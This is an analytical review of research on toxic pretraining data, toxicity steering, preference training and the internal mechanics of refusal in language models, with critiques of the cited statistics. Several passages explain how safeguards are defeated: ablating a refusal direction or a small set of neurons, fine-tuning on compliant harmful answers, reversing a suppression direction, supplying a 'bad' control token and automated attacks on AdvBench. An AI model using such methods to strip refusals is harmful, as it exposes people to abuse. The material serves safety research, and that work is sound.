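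The thresholds apply to links between two names, so they don't carry over to toxicity. But they are very low compared with the size of a web corpus. If one token in 10,000 belonged to abusive text, a corpus of 20 billion tokens would still contain 2 million tokens of abuse. A mild filter might therefore leave enough for a model to form a usable representation of toxicity.

### Adding 4chan to C4

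For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained OLMo-1B from scratch on a fixed amount of C4, the web corpus that Longpre and colleagues had filtered. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its lack of restraint, raising the toxic share from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points. The resulting corpora ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture, using different random seeds.

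The amount of C4 was fixed, so no model lost ordinary text, a loss that complicated the interpretation of Longpre and colleagues' results. However, models with more 4chan data also trained on more tokens, up to 28% more. The extra training seems to have done little for general ability, since the average score on eight standard tests was 0.52 without 4chan data and 0.51 with 25% 4chan data. In a separate comparison at equal numbers of tokens, accuracy on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, stayed between 31.2% and 32.8%.

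The base models became better at detecting toxicity as the share of 4chan in their pretraining data grew. Li and colleagues gave each model four worked examples and asked it to say, yes or no, whether a text from ToxiGen was toxic. The finding agrees with the earlier filtering results and extends them to models not fine-tuned on toxicity labels.

To look for the cause, the researchers took the clean model and the model with 25% 4chan data and fitted a separate linear probe to each attention head, a small unit within a layer that combines information from different tokens. They used 8,960 ToxiGen texts, four-fifths for fitting and the rest for testing. Average accuracy was slightly higher in the toxic-data model, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points for the gain. This interval describes differences among the heads of these two models and doesn't measure how much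 the gain would vary if someone trained another pair. The toxic-data model also had more heads with unusually accurate probes, which matters because the steering method adjusts only the most accurate heads.

They also fitted probes on a different set of labelled comments and found the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's best toxicity direction. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the clean model and 11 for the toxic-data model. Both lists are mostly unrelated words and fragments, such as "lava" in one and "helm" in the other. Some of the tokens that might count as toxic are names for groups, such as "Gay" and "Jews". Counting those as toxic would repeat a common error of toxicity filters, so the difference of five tokens is weak evidence.

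Neither test measures entanglement in the larger models, because Li and colleagues did not estimate the directions of other features to compare with the toxicity direction. A probe could separate toxic from harmless text very accurately even if its direction overlapped heavily with those for slang or anger. Li and colleagues' claim that toxicity becomes less entangled in OLMo-1B is therefore an inference from the toy experiment and from slightly better probes.

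It is also uncertain how well probe accuracy predicts control. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested 24 families of concepts and reports that simple steering works when a concept is linearly accessible in a form aligned with the model's output, and fails when the concept is present only in a nonlinear form. This supports the link Li and colleagues rely on. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), however, argues that separability gives no information about the side effects of steering at right angles to the intended direction, and cites earlier cases in which separability correlated only weakly with the results. The best evidence for the claim comes from experiments that try to control the models.

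### Controlling the models

Li and colleagues tried four methods. The simplest was a prompt asking for respectful, unbiased text. Steering, which they call inference-time intervention, shifted the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity while the model generated text, at a weak, medium or strong setting. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to follow instructions in the usual way. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trained the model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other.

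They then generated continuations for 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, the test by Gehman and colleagues, and used Perspective to score the continuations' toxicity from 0 to 100. To see how much control worsened general language modeling, they measured each model's loss on ordinary web text. Lower numbers are better throughout the table.

| Method | ToxiGen, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean data | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
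|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
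| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Training on 4chan data made the model considerably more toxic when no control method was applied, as expected, but with every control method it ended up less toxic than the model trained on clean data. A developer who releases base models, or whose users can switch the controls off, would get only the increase in toxicity.

The strongest result came from weak steering on ToxiGen, which reduced toxicity to 16.25 in the 4chan model but only to 36.30 in the clean one, at almost the same loss. The 4chan model was also less toxic under weak steering than the clean model was under strong steering, which reduced the clean model's fluency much more.

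Stronger steering lowered the 4chan model's ToxiGen score to 2.63, but it is less attractive because it also raised the model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23 (a perplexity increase from about 14 to 25). Medium and strong steering each raised the loss about twice as much in the 4chan model as in the clean one, although the geometric argument implies that suppressing a less entangled feature should raise the loss less. The same setting may move the 4chan model's activations further, so comparing toxicity at a similar loss is fairer.

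On RealToxicityPrompts, the 4chan model's advantage in that comparison was much smaller. The 4chan model under weak steering had a toxicity score of 20.09 and a loss of 2.65, while the clean model under medium steering had a score of 20.41 and a loss of 2.72. The 4chan data made practically no difference when the 4chan model was under medium steering, with a score of 14.28 and a loss of 2.85, and the clean model was under strong steering, with a score of 13.33 and a loss of 2.88.

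The choice of tests may explain the gap. ToxiGen consists of statements about minority groups, and the added 4chan posts closely match that subject because they came from a board devoted to "politically incorrect" discussion. The researchers also fitted probes on ToxiGen. If they used those probes for steering, RealToxicityPrompts better measures how well steering works on other kinds of abuse.

Supervised fine-tuning benefited least from the 4chan data. After fine-tuning, the 4chan model's toxicity was 1.65 points lower than the clean model's on ToxiGen and 2.22 points lower on RealToxicityPrompts, with a slightly higher loss. These differences could be noise, since each mixture had two training runs and no reported variation for these scores. Fine-tuning reduced the 4chan model's toxicity on ToxiGen by almost 12 points, compared with about 2 for the clean model, but most of that reduction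 only offset the toxicity that the 4chan data had added.

DPO gave a much larger benefit, and this result is the strongest reason to think the effect extends beyond steering. On RealToxicityPrompts, DPO reduced the 4chan model's score from 46.08 to 13.02 and hardly changed the clean model's. A clearer concept of toxicity might explain this, because it would give preference training something distinct to suppress. Or the model may have learned abuse as part of 4chan's unusual style, so that training it to write like an assistant suppressed both. The second explanation accounts well for the removal of the added toxicity, but less clearly for why the 4chan model then scored lower than the clean one.

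### Why the benefit stops growing

For steered models, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan data rose to 10%, then began to rise again, though it remained below that of the clean model. With DPO, toxicity changed little between 10% and 15%. The ToxiGen scores for DPO were 38.86 with no 4chan data, 33.91 at 5%, 27.45 at 10%, 26.88 at 15% and 29.34 at 20%.

A likely explanation is that toxic text has two effects that grow at different rates. The first posts teach the model to represent toxicity more distinctly, which makes toxicity much easier to control. Once it has a reasonably distinct direction, further posts add little to this effect, just as entanglement in the toy experiment levelled off near the average for other features. But every further post still trains the model to write like 4chan, so there is more toxicity to suppress. Past some share of the training data, the second effect outweighs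 the first. Li and colleagues do not test this explanation directly, and they call for work on the exact relationship between frequency and control.

The best share of toxic text will probably depend on the model, the corpus and the method of control. Li and colleagues advise developers to find it by experiment and say that 25% was deliberately excessive. They selected the 10% model because it did best on the steering test, so its steering scores on ToxiGen may be somewhat inflated. The DPO results depend less on this choice, since the 15% model scored nearly the same.

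### The adversarial test

The researchers also attacked four models using 200 prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. The attack was an automated search that uses a model's internals to find inputs that elicit harmful text. Without steering, it succeeded on 80% of prompts for the clean model and 82% for the 10% model. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 10% model. Based on these results, Li and colleagues suggest that toxic pretraining data can make a model more resistant to attack.

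The last two figures correspond to 92 and 77 successes out of 200. If both models were equally vulnerable, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.4225 × 0.5775 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.049,

where 0.4225 is the combined success rate. The observed difference of 0.075 is about 1.5 standard errors, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.13. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 points in the clean model's favour to 17 points in the 4chan model's favour. By the usual standard, the difference is not distinguishable from chance.

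This calculation treats the two sets of prompts as independent. If the researchers used the same 200 prompts for both models, a paired test would be more sensitive, but it requires the number of prompts on which the outcomes differed, which the paper does not give. The result would be significant if that number were below about 59.

Strong steering also left the 4chan model less fluent, with a loss of 3.23 compared with 2.88 for the clean model. Lower fluency alone may reduce the number of usable harmful answers a model produces. Steering clearly helped both models, but there is little evidence here that training on 4chan data added to the protection.

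### An extreme source and an ordinary filter

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* claims a "definitive answer" to whether developers should filter toxic text. That claim is too strong, because the experiment compared C4 with C4 plus text from a very unusual forum and did not filter anything. An ordinary filter removes a much more mixed collection of text.

Even C4, the cleanest training set in the comparison, contains some toxic documents, as the earlier filtering studies found, and the model trained on C4 alone still wrote a good deal of toxic text. The results are therefore better evidence about adding toxic text to a conventionally filtered corpus than about removing the toxic text that remains in it.

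4chan differs from C4 in more than toxicity. Its posts are short, informal and conversational, and many are harmless. Li and colleagues did not train a model on C4 plus the same number of harmless forum posts, which would have shown how much of the benefit comes from informal writing.

A closer test of the practical question would train one model on a normal corpus and another on the same corpus with its toxic documents replaced by an equal amount of harmless text, then apply identical steering and preference training to both.

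### Other experiments since 2025

A search of papers up to October 2026 found no independent replication of the 4chan experiment and no version of it on a substantially larger model. Several later papers are relevant to parts of it, but their findings don't all agree.

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence for removing or suppressing toxic text. They trained four models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters on a billion tokens of web text. One of their filters replaced text that a toxicity classifier scored above 0.25 with clean text, to keep the amount of data the same. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, this filter reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 from 59% to 36%. DPO on the unfiltered model reduced it only to 43%, and filtering beat DPO on this measure for all four models.

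The same classifier filtered the training data and later scored the models' output, which favours filtering in the comparison. Coalson and colleagues did not apply DPO to the filtered models, so the result does not contradict the claim that filtered models respond less to later control. It does show that filtering alone can work better than preference training alone, which matters to a developer who can use only one of them.

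Their main proposal leaves the toxic text in the corpus but changes what the model learns from it. They estimate which training tokens most increase toxic output, then penalize the model for predicting those tokens, which make up about 2% of the total. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, this reduced the chance of a toxic continuation to 6.5%, and adding DPO reduced it to 4.8%. But perplexity rose from 18.7 to 22.2, while the ordinary filter left it almost unchanged.

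Coalson and colleagues then computed a toxicity direction for each model from the difference between its average activations on toxic and harmless prompts. In the ordinary model, adding more of this direction steadily increased toxicity. In the penalized model, adding it had no effect, but subtracting it raised the toxicity score to its maximum of 1.0. That result is hard to reconcile with their description of the penalized models as lacking toxic directions. The activations evidently contain a direction that suppresses toxicity, and anyone with access to the weights could reverse it. The model seems to have learned what to avoid from toxic text, much as Li and colleagues hoped, though without first becoming more toxic.

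The penalized model was also more resistant to the kind of automated attack that Li and colleagues used. The attack succeeded on 22% of 100 prompts, compared with 39% to 43% for the ordinary and DPO models. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, whereas the one in the 4chan experiment could be.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studies a different kind of undesirable text, writing about AI systems that misbehave. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI improved the models more than only filtering out discussion of misbehaviour. The paper describes this as consistent with research in which toxic content helped models represent bad outputs, but says filtering will probably still be important in some deployments, especially for technical knowledge. The result supports the 4chan experiment only indirectly, because the added documents were good examples instead of toxic ones.

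*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) is the closest follow-up on refusals. It starts with a partly trained OLMo-2-1B model (49 billion tokens) and trains separate copies on a final 500 million tokens of different kinds of text. One copy received ordinary web pages, and another received harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. After identical fine-tuning that included refusals, both copies refused harmful requests at nearly the same rate.

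The difference appeared during DPO on UltraFeedback, the general preference dataset that Li and colleagues also used. DPO reduced refusals of harmful requests by 32.2 percentage points in the model that had finished on web pages and by 24.0 in the one that had finished on safety text. When the researchers trained the models to do arithmetic by reinforcement learning, refusals fell by 16.9 and 6.1 points respectively. Because DPO on this dataset can make a model refuse less, a lower toxicity score after DPO in the 4chan experiment doesn't imply better refusals.

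The protection depended heavily on when the safety text appeared in training, and it largely disappeared when Lu and colleagues followed that text with the same amount of ordinary web text. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) instead reports benefits from introducing safety measures at the start of pretraining or a fifth of the way through. The two findings may be compatible if the early measures continue to the end. Both differ from Merullo and colleagues' results on facts, which depended on total exposure rather than timing.

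The protection also shrank as the amount of earlier training grew. On the full set of prompts, it was 9.1 points when the 500 million tokens came after 49 billion tokens of training, 3.0 points after 504 billion, and about 0.5 points after 4 trillion. Varying the amount of safety text at the 49-billion-token point suggested that the protection depended on that text's share of all training. Current models train on trillions of tokens, so a share like the 10% in the 4chan experiment would require a very large amount of toxic text.

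Lu and colleagues did not train a copy on the harmful scenarios without the critiques, so they can't separate the effect of exposure to harm from that of exposure to criticism of it. Another copy was trained on general writing about values and AI conduct. That writing contained more explicit refusal language but gave no consistent protection, so simple imitation of refusals is a poor explanation for the protection. The safety text also made the model refuse more harmless requests, and a separate classifier detected at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' answers were. The model kept more of its tendency to refuse but did not become much better at choosing when to refuse.

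## How a refusal depends on recognizing a request

To refuse the right requests, a model must represent the request, its activations must signal that the request is harmful, and it must have learned to decline in response to that signal. Refusal training mostly teaches the last step, while filtering pretraining data could weaken the signal.

### Harmfulness and refusal inside a chat model

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that in each of 13 open chat models, a single direction in the activations controls refusal. Removing it stops the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding more of it makes them refuse harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) complicates this account by reporting that steering along four distinct refusal directions produces refusals in different styles.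 Neither result settles whether a refusal direction also represents harmfulness, as many researchers had assumed.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested that assumption on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A chat model receives the user's request inside a template, a set of fixed tokens that mark where the request ends and the reply begins. The researchers compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template. At both points, the model has read the whole request. When they left out the closing template tokens, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85% in Llama 2, from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2. Part of the decision to refuse therefore seems to form after the request ends.

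A well-trained model usually refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so it is hard to tell whether its activations represent harmfulness or refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the models' mistakes. They averaged activations separately for harmful requests that a model refused and harmless requests that it answered, then checked which average the activations for its mistakes resembled more. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model wrongly answered mostly resembled the harmful average, and harmless requests that it wrongly refused mostly resembled the harmless one. At the end of the template that follows the request, the pattern reversed, and the activations reflected whether the model was about to refuse or answer.

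Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction for steering. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. The two directions are close to perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine of about 0.1.

In a further test, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it as "No". The harmfulness direction changes the model's assessment of the request, whereas the refusal direction seems to push the model towards a negative reply whatever the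 question. They also found that harmfulness directions differ between categories of risk more than refusal directions do, so several concepts of harm may trigger the same tendency to refuse.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, repeated the comparison on 15 chat models from four developers, using requests on which two models disagreed. For models A and B, they computed

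Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1,

where π(A) is the chance that A's harmfulness score ranks a request that A refused above one that A answered, and π(B) is the same for B. If both models score requests identically, whatever the score gets right about A it gets wrong about B, and Π is 0. If each score follows its own model's decisions, Π is positive. The median was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 at the end of the template. For comparison, a model's own probability of opening its reply with a refusal gave 0.45. At the end of the template, the early layers were as independent of the decision as the end of the request, and the link to the decision appeared around the middle of the network. Zhao and colleagues' distinction therefore holds up well across models.

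### What base models already separate

Models partly separate harmful from harmless requests before any safety training. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models using XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. For example, one prompt asks how to kill a Python process and its pair asks how to kill a person. He tested each probe on types of prompt it had not seen in training. The table gives AUC scores on the scale that Longpre and colleagues used. OR-Bench is a separate collection of toxic and harmless prompts that all sound dangerous.

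| Base model | Base probe, XSTest | New probe on the chat version, XSTest | Base probe, OR-Bench | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 87.8 | 89.9 | 74.7 | 29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.8 | 94.8 | 66.9 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.9 | 95.1 | 70.2 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93.1 | 94.8 | 84.0 | 29 |

The best classifier that saw only the text reached 72.8 on XSTest, so the activations contain information that the words alone do not. Chat training added only about 2 to 5 points. A probe trained on the base model also worked on the chat version without adjustment, with AUC changes ranging from −0.6 to +2.7 points. Chat training evidently preserves much of the distinction that pretraining produced.

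Base models also refuse some requests. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that base models declined 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, compared with 90% and 3% for chat models. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured refusal rates on harmful requests of 48% for Llama-3-8B, 35% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 16% for Mistral-7B before any alignment. They then searched each model for a small set of neurons, less than 1% of the total, that could produce refusals by itself. Switching those neurons off ended nearly all refusals on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, and raised the share of requests that succeeded from 33–48% to 88–91%. Switching off the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect.

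The search rewarded refusals from the chosen neurons and compliance from the rest of the network, so a clean division between them is partly a product of the method. The chosen neurons may also produce refusals without detecting harm. Yu and colleagues found that repeated searches of the same model gave sets of neurons that overlapped by only 26%, which suggests that the model can produce refusals in many ways.

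A base model may also have been trained on a good deal of chatbot writing. Kissane and colleagues' *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that chat training strengthened existing refusal mechanisms in Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B. It reports contrary evidence for LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predates ChatGPT. A comment on the paper adds that neither Qwen 1.5 nor Gemma 2 was trained on unfiltered web text. Some refusals by base models may therefore be imitations of chatbots in the training data.

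None of these experiments varied the pretraining data, so they show only that pretraining produces a distinction that refusal training could use. The closest evidence that the data matter is the small gain in probe accuracy from adding 4chan posts, but that result concerns toxic statements, not requests.

### Harm, or the sound of harm

A probe that separates two sets of requests may be detecting any difference between them. If the harmful set mentions weapons and the harmless set asks for recipes, the probe could succeed by detecting the topic. XSTest prevents the simplest version of this error, but the last two columns of the table show that much of the problem remains. On OR-Bench, the probes' advantage over the text-only classifier shrank to between 3 and 20 points, and they flagged 29% to 42% of prompts that only sounded harmful. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so a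 test that used only those as its harmless set would have made the probes look much more accurate.

Tsatsos cites a 2026 study by Cheng Wang and colleagues in which similar probes relied on trigger words and the phrasing of instructions, and simple word-count classifiers did just as well. Mishra and colleagues found a comparable weakness when they reworded harmful requests to sound innocent and harmless ones to sound alarming. With 2,000 training examples of each kind, a linear probe on the chat model's activations at the end of the request reached an AUC of 81, while a classifier using only a general-purpose numerical summary of the sentence reached 79. Zhao and colleagues' score, based on closeness to the two averages, reached 65, below a word-count classifier at 75.

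The probe clearly beat the sentence classifier only on harmful requests with a persuasive justification, where it scored 11 points higher and did better in all 15 models. The activations therefore contain some information about harm beyond how a sentence sounds, but ordinary probe scores can exaggerate how much.

A high probe score after pretraining is therefore weak evidence that a filtered model can still recognize harmful requests. Words such as "kill" and "bomb" remain common in news and fiction after toxicity filtering, so the model could still detect alarming words but be worse at telling whether a request is harmful. It could then score nearly as well as an unfiltered model, unless the test pairs each harmful request with a harmless one that sounds the same.

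### Extending refusals to new requests

Refusal training covers very few of the requests that a model will receive. In one experiment, *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three small Qwen1.5 models on safe answers to 1,000 prompts. The models then complied with fewer than 1% of 320 HarmBench requests, which they could not have done by memorizing the 1,000 prompts.

A plausible explanation is that training links refusal to features that the examples share and the model already represents. If the model represents the examples as requests to hurt someone, it should also refuse requests involving new ways of hurting someone. If it has no such representation, it may learn to refuse based on something shallower, such as tone or a few words. The wrongly refused requests in Zhao and colleagues' study fit this second case, because the models refused them even though the activations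 at the end of the request resembled those for harmless requests.

Refusal training could teach a model a concept it lacks, as well as use one it already has. But teaching a new concept may take a great many examples, because even long fine-tuning did not restore toxicity detection in Longpre and colleagues' filtered models.

### Three ways a filter could break a refusal

Suppose a pupil asks a chatbot for ten short messages to a girl in his class, each written as if by a different stranger, saying that the school was nicer before she came. The request contains no insult or threat, but a good model would decline it because the messages would make one person's cruelty look like many people's opinion.

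In the worst case, a filter removes both online examples of such campaigns and the pages that describe them, so the model never forms a concept of them. It understands every word of the request, but its activations do not distinguish it from a request for ten birthday greetings. Refusal examples about slurs and threats generalize poorly to this request, so the model writes the messages. A probe would also fail, even with many labelled examples. Such a complete loss seems unlikely for bullying, because novels, newspapers and advice columns all describe it and filters miss much of what they target.

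The model's concept might instead be too coarse. It may have learned from the remaining text that hostility between schoolchildren is bad, but not how taking part in it differs from discussing it. The pupil's request then looks much like a teacher's request for sample messages for a lesson, or the girl's question about how to answer such messages. Refusal training can make the model decline all three requests or answer all three, but it cannot easily teach the model to tell them apart. This is the most plausible of the three failures, because Tsatsos's probes already confuse harmful and harmless requests in ordinary base models, and a filter that removes counterspeech and explanation along with abuse could make the confusion worse. Refusal examples that pair the pupil's request with the teacher's would help, if the developer thinks to include them.

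A model can also recognize harm without that recognition leading it to refuse. Such a model would say that the messages would hurt the girl, but still write them when asked. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) produced this combination by fine-tuning three chat models on 300 harmful instructions with compliant answers. The models then complied with 97% to 98% of harmful cybersecurity requests, yet probes on their later layers still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC above 97. The researchers fitted new probes after the fine-tuning, so the result does not establish that the original representation survived unchanged. But Zhao and colleagues, who kept their original scoring method, also found that harmfulness scores hardly changed after 50 to 400 examples of compliance.

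Those experiments broke the link by fine-tuning, and it is less clear how a filter would do so. One possibility follows from the base models that refuse. A toxicity classifier may delete a whole web page that quotes a hateful request and a chatbot's refusal, because of the hateful text in the request. Refusal training would then have to create the link from scratch, and if its examples were about drugs and weapons, the model might not learn to refuse to write the ten messages. This is speculation, but it is testable. If probes distinguish the pupil's request from the teacher's and the model still writes the messages, the developer needs more refusal examples, not more pretraining data.

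### When earlier exposure makes a model easier to turn back

All three failures are reasons to leave harmful text in the corpus. One reason to remove it is that refusal training may hide what a model learned from that text without erasing it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) argues that risks absorbed early in pretraining are much harder to remove than more superficial ones.

DangerLens, an experiment by Yang and colleagues, is relevant to this argument but did not vary pretraining. The researchers took Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters and fine-tuned one copy of each on 1,000 harmful, compliant answers. They then gave that copy and an untouched one the same safety training, after which both complied with fewer than 1% of HarmBench requests. Finally, they fine-tuned both copies on harmful answers and measured how quickly compliance returned.

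After 200 harmful examples, compliance had risen more in the previously exposed copy, by 6.7 percentage points at 0.5 billion parameters, 12.1 at 4 billion and 4.1 at 7 billion. The first two gaps are large compared with the variation across three training runs. The gap at 7 billion is weak evidence on its own because the standard deviations were 7 to 8 points, but the exposed copy's increase remained larger at every later measurement. At 4 billion, the gap had disappeared after 800 examples.

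Yang and colleagues also translated the models' activations during refusals into the 20 closest vocabulary items and counted how many named a harmful goal or a means to it. Before the second round of harmful training, the exposed copies averaged slightly more of these. The largest difference was 0.106 items per list of 20, or about one extra item in every nine or ten lists.

The exposed copies practiced complying, which is quite different from reading abuse on a web page. They also had an extra phase of training, while the other copies had no matching phase on harmless text. Every phase apparently used the same 1,000 prompts, so the exposed copies may simply have relearned answers they had already seen. A pretraining version of the experiment would need to vary the harmful documents, hold the total amount of text constant and use new examples for the final attack.

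## Labelling or rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

Developers can label or rewrite harmful text instead of deleting it. Labelling is meant to teach the model to distinguish abuse from ordinary writing. Rewriting, called recontextualization, keeps much of the content but makes the text explain the harm. If a model needs exposure to harmful text to recognize harm, these methods should reduce harmful output while weakening recognition less than filtering does.

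### Labels in front of the text

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues tested a method called conditional training. They scored each sentence or line x with a function R, which gives higher scores to better text, and put one of two special control tokens in front of it:

c = "good" if R(x) ≥ t, and "bad" if R(x) < t.

The model then learns to predict x given c. The comment about the worthless idiot stays in the corpus, but the model learns it as an example of what follows a "bad" token. To get polite text, the developer starts the output with the "good" token. Raising t makes a filter delete more text, but in conditional training it only changes the label on some of the text.

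*Safety Pretraining* summarizes the result as lower toxicity than fine-tuning, in models of around 100 million parameters. When Korbak and colleagues introduced the "good" and "bad" tokens to a model that had already finished pretraining, its alignment and general ability both fell over the first 100 million tokens of fine-tuning. The method also has a weakness for models with public weights, because anyone running the model can supply the "bad" token instead of the "good" one.

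Google used control tokens for toxicity in PaLM 2. According to *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney et al., 2024), a paper on an open pretraining corpus, Google identified toxic text with Perspective but did not document the threshold, or describe the tokens in enough detail for anyone to reproduce the method.

*Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues, 2023) compared labelling each training sample with a raw toxicity score and labelling it with a written instruction that indicates how toxic it is. The written instruction worked better. It reduced the probability of toxic output by up to 61%, preserved accuracy on five standard tasks, and raised AUC on four bias-detection tasks by 1.3%.

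Longpre and colleagues found that filters reduce both toxic output and the ability to identify toxicity, so a method that reduces only toxic output would be a clear improvement. But the 1.3% gain is smaller than the gap between their two sets of Social Bias Frames scores for unfiltered C4, so it is safer to conclude that detection did not get worse than that it improved.

### Six grades of harm

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues combined labelling with rewriting, choosing the treatment by how harmful each text was. They worked with the corpus of SmolLM2, a family of small open models. The corpus contains educational web pages, mathematics, computer code and synthetic textbooks. A language model scored the web text from 0 to 5 using a written rubric.

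| Score | What the text may contain | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsafe | None |
| 1 | Mild swearing, passing references to alcohol | Rewriting |
| 2 | Minor personal insults, casual medical or financial advice | Rewriting |
| 3 | Stereotypes, moderate violence, brief mentions of weapons | Rewriting |
| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, detailed references to crime | Conversion into refusals and moral lessons |
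| 5 | Hate speech, threats, instructions for harmful acts | Conversion into refusals and moral lessons |

The rubric leaves room for disagreement. The comment about the worthless idiot could count as a minor personal insult, which scores 2, or as an aggressive derogatory term directed at an individual, which scores 4. The score determines whether the comment becomes an explanation or a refusal.

GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, supplied the reference scores. Running it on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so Maini and colleagues used two smaller classifiers and took the higher of their scores. The combined classifier caught 95% of the text that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or above, and 75% of the text it had scored 3 or above. A profanity checker of the kind used on the Pile caught 3% and 9%, respectively. Much of that difference comes from text that few people would call harmful, since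 a single "damn" is enough for a score of 1. The combined classifier often gave a different score from GPT-4o-mini, with an average F1 of 0.36 across the six scores. The researchers chose it anyway because they cared more about missing harmful text than about flagging harmless text.

Llama-3.1-8B rewrote the harmful text in a randomly chosen style, such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a conversation between a parent and child. The prompts required it to keep all the core ideas, explain why any sensitive idea was sensitive, and make every sentence safe when read alone. Early prompts produced bland summaries that left out important details, and asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud worked much better. The rewriting produced about 100 billion tokens of synthetic text.

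In one example, the original text is a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewritten version is a conversation in which a child asks about a picture of people hanging from trees, and a parent explains that lynchings were connected to racism. The published excerpt conveys what was wrong but omits the town, the year and the fact that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The conversation continues past the excerpt, so these details may appear later.

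For text with a score of 4 or 5, the model wrote a dialogue in which one person makes a harmful request based on the text and the other politely declines, explains why and may suggest an alternative. For example, the comment might become a request for help humiliating a newcomer. Llama then turned these dialogues into short articles that teach the same moral lesson without the conversation.

They also tested a special token called a harmfulness tag, which they inserted at random places in unsafe text, amounting to 5% of its length, and never in safe text. The model learns to predict the tag wherever text is harmful. A search procedure called SafeBeam can use these predictions while the model writes. It keeps several possible continuations, calculates how likely the tag is to come next in each, discards the half with the highest probabilities, and continues with the most fluent of the rest.

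### What happened with safe text alone

Maini and colleagues pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different data mixtures and gave them all the same instruction and refusal training. Every model refused nearly all harmful requests, so this test could not distinguish between them. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Even harmless fine-tuning like this tends to erode refusals. The second column shows how often harmful requests succeeded afterwards.

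| Pretraining data | Successful harmful requests (%) | Average on nine general tests (%) | TriviaQA, a test of facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8 | 42.8 | 35.2 |
| Text with score 0 only | 43.8 | 42.7 | 34.6 |
| Score 0 and rewritten text | 33.6 | 43.5 | 33.0 |
| Score 0, rewritten text and refusals | 25.1 | – | – |
| Score 0, rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons | 20.0 | 42.9 | 33.3 |

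The first two rows compare filtering with doing nothing, and the filtered model complied more often. This is the most direct evidence so far that filtering can weaken refusals. The model's average on general tests hardly changed, so a general loss of ability, which was a serious problem for the earlier toxicity studies, is an unlikely explanation.

The filter was unusually strict, though. It removed anything that scored 1 or more, which could include a brief mention of religion or a page of amateur financial advice. No model was trained with only the text that scored 4 or 5 removed, which is closer to what most developers would want. There was also no model trained with the same amount of text removed at random.

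The five-point gap is also modest. If the two models' results were independent, reaching statistical significance by the usual standard would take about 750 test prompts per model, even ignoring variation between training runs. All the models had learned to refuse, and the effect appeared only after the mathematics fine-tuning, so it concerns how well refusals last under further training.

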